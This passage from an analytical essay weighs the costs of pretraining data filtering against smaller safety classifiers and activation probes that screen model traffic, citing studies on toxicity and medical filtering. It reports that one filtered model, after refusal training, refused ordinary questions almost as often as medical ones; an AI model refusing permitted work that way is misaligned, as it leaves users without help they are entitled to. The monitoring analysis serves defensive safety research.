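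The company could lose these savings if filtering makes the model worse at useful science. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a slight loss in biology from filtering out medical text. Filtering whole documents also removed about as much non-medical text as medical text. If the company's revenue is 200 units, losing 0.2% of it because some biologists choose another model would cancel the savings.

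A second model for specialists would cost far more than the smaller guard saves. Training one from scratch would cost another 20 units. Continuing to train the filtered model, as Kyle O'Brien proposes, would be cheaper. In the token-filtering experiments, filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, and the researchers conclude from this that a developer could put the removed knowledge back reasonably efficiently. But even if that took only 5% of the original training cost, it would cost 1 unit, more than twice what the smaller guard saves.

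A developer that has already decided to filter for another reason, such as the risk of stolen weights, will pay for the filtering anyway, so the whole 0.6 units is a gain.

Many of the costs of building a guard would also stay the same if it were smaller. Someone still has to write the rules, produce training examples and pay people to attack the result. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest system, with rewards of up to $35,000. A company that switched to a smaller guard would need to repeat much of this testing before relying on the new one.

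### Whether filtering makes probes worse

If filtering makes probes less precise, as the medical experiments suggested it might, the company could lose the cheapest part of its guard.

Research on toxic language gave early evidence that filtering can make a model worse at detecting what was removed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed different amounts of toxic text from two datasets, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on what was left, and fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text. Every filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one, by 0.7% to 5.2% of the unfiltered model's score for one dataset and 0.5% to 2.7% for the other.

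The strictest filters also removed about 40% of the text, so some of the loss may have come from having less data. But the kind of text mattered too, since removing the *least* toxic 8% of one dataset made the model 1.4% better at identifying toxic text.

Those models were fine-tuned classifiers, whereas *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested probes. The team trained models with about 1 billion weights on the same clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Probes identified toxic text better in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was more noticeable among the best probes, which are the ones a company would want to use.

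Toxicity filtering may be a poor guide to hazard filtering, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a model trained without toxic text has seen most of the same words in harmless settings, so it has to learn a subtle distinction. A model trained without medicine only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier. This would explain why probes on the filtered models detected medical text almost as well, with a gap that shrank as the models grew.

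It would also explain why probes on the token-filtered models had trouble telling medical subjects apart, since all of medicine was unfamiliar to those models. Models whose training data was filtered by removing whole documents did better on this test. That is somewhat reassuring, because the main experiments on weapons-related knowledge also removed whole documents, but the researchers ran this test only on models with 61 million weights.

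The filtered models were also trained to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Models that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Document filtering had done less damage to the probes, but it made refusal training work worse, and the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

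A probe that could detect only the subject, much like OpenAI's first stage, would probably pass more harmless biology to the second classifier. In the example above, the saving from a classifier a third of the size would disappear if the probe passed on three times as many exchanges, or about 16.5% of traffic.

If the probe became too unreliable to use, the company might have to go back to a cascade of two separate classifiers. Its guard would then cost 6.6 units instead of 0.8, and the extra cost would be about ten times what the smaller classifier was supposed to save.

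No published study seems to have tested probes for dangerous content on generators trained with and without hazard filtering. The medical experiments come closest, but they tested whether probes could identify topics, not whether probes could catch dangerous exchanges at a very low false positive rate. The missing experiment would be fairly cheap because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could train the same kind of probe on each model and compare how many dangerous exchanges the probes catch.

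### Who could still save

Operators that host open-weight models have the most to gain, because many of them probably run a separate guard on every exchange. Suppose a host runs a generator with 32 billion weights and screens all its traffic with a guard that has 8 billion. If computing cost is proportional to the number of weights and both models process the same text, the guard costs 25% as much as the generator. A guard with 1 billion weights would cost about 3% as much, saving about $22 for every $100 spent on the generator.

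The guard's share of the cost can be even higher for generators that use only some of their weights for each token, as many large open-weight models do. These generators are cheaper to run than others of the same size, while the guard costs the same. The host also pays nothing for filtering the training data, since the model's developer has already done it.

Such a host has the weights and can read the model's internal states, so it could use probes instead. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes low-cost probes that detected attempts to extract private information from Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model of the size in this example. But the host would need both labelled examples of dangerous exchanges and software that gives the probe access to those states, so a small company may find it easier to download a finished guard.

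Sharing probes could reduce that work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model remained about as accurate on two later versions, one trained for reasoning and one for chat. A developer could therefore publish a probe with its base model for hosts of modified versions to use. The hosts would have to set their own thresholds, since the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

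A company that builds its product on someone else's hosted model usually can't see the model's internal states. If it wants its own guard in addition to the provider's, it has to pay for a separate classifier, and a smaller one would save it money.

None of these operators would save anything if they needed the larger guard anyway for fraud, violence and other harms.
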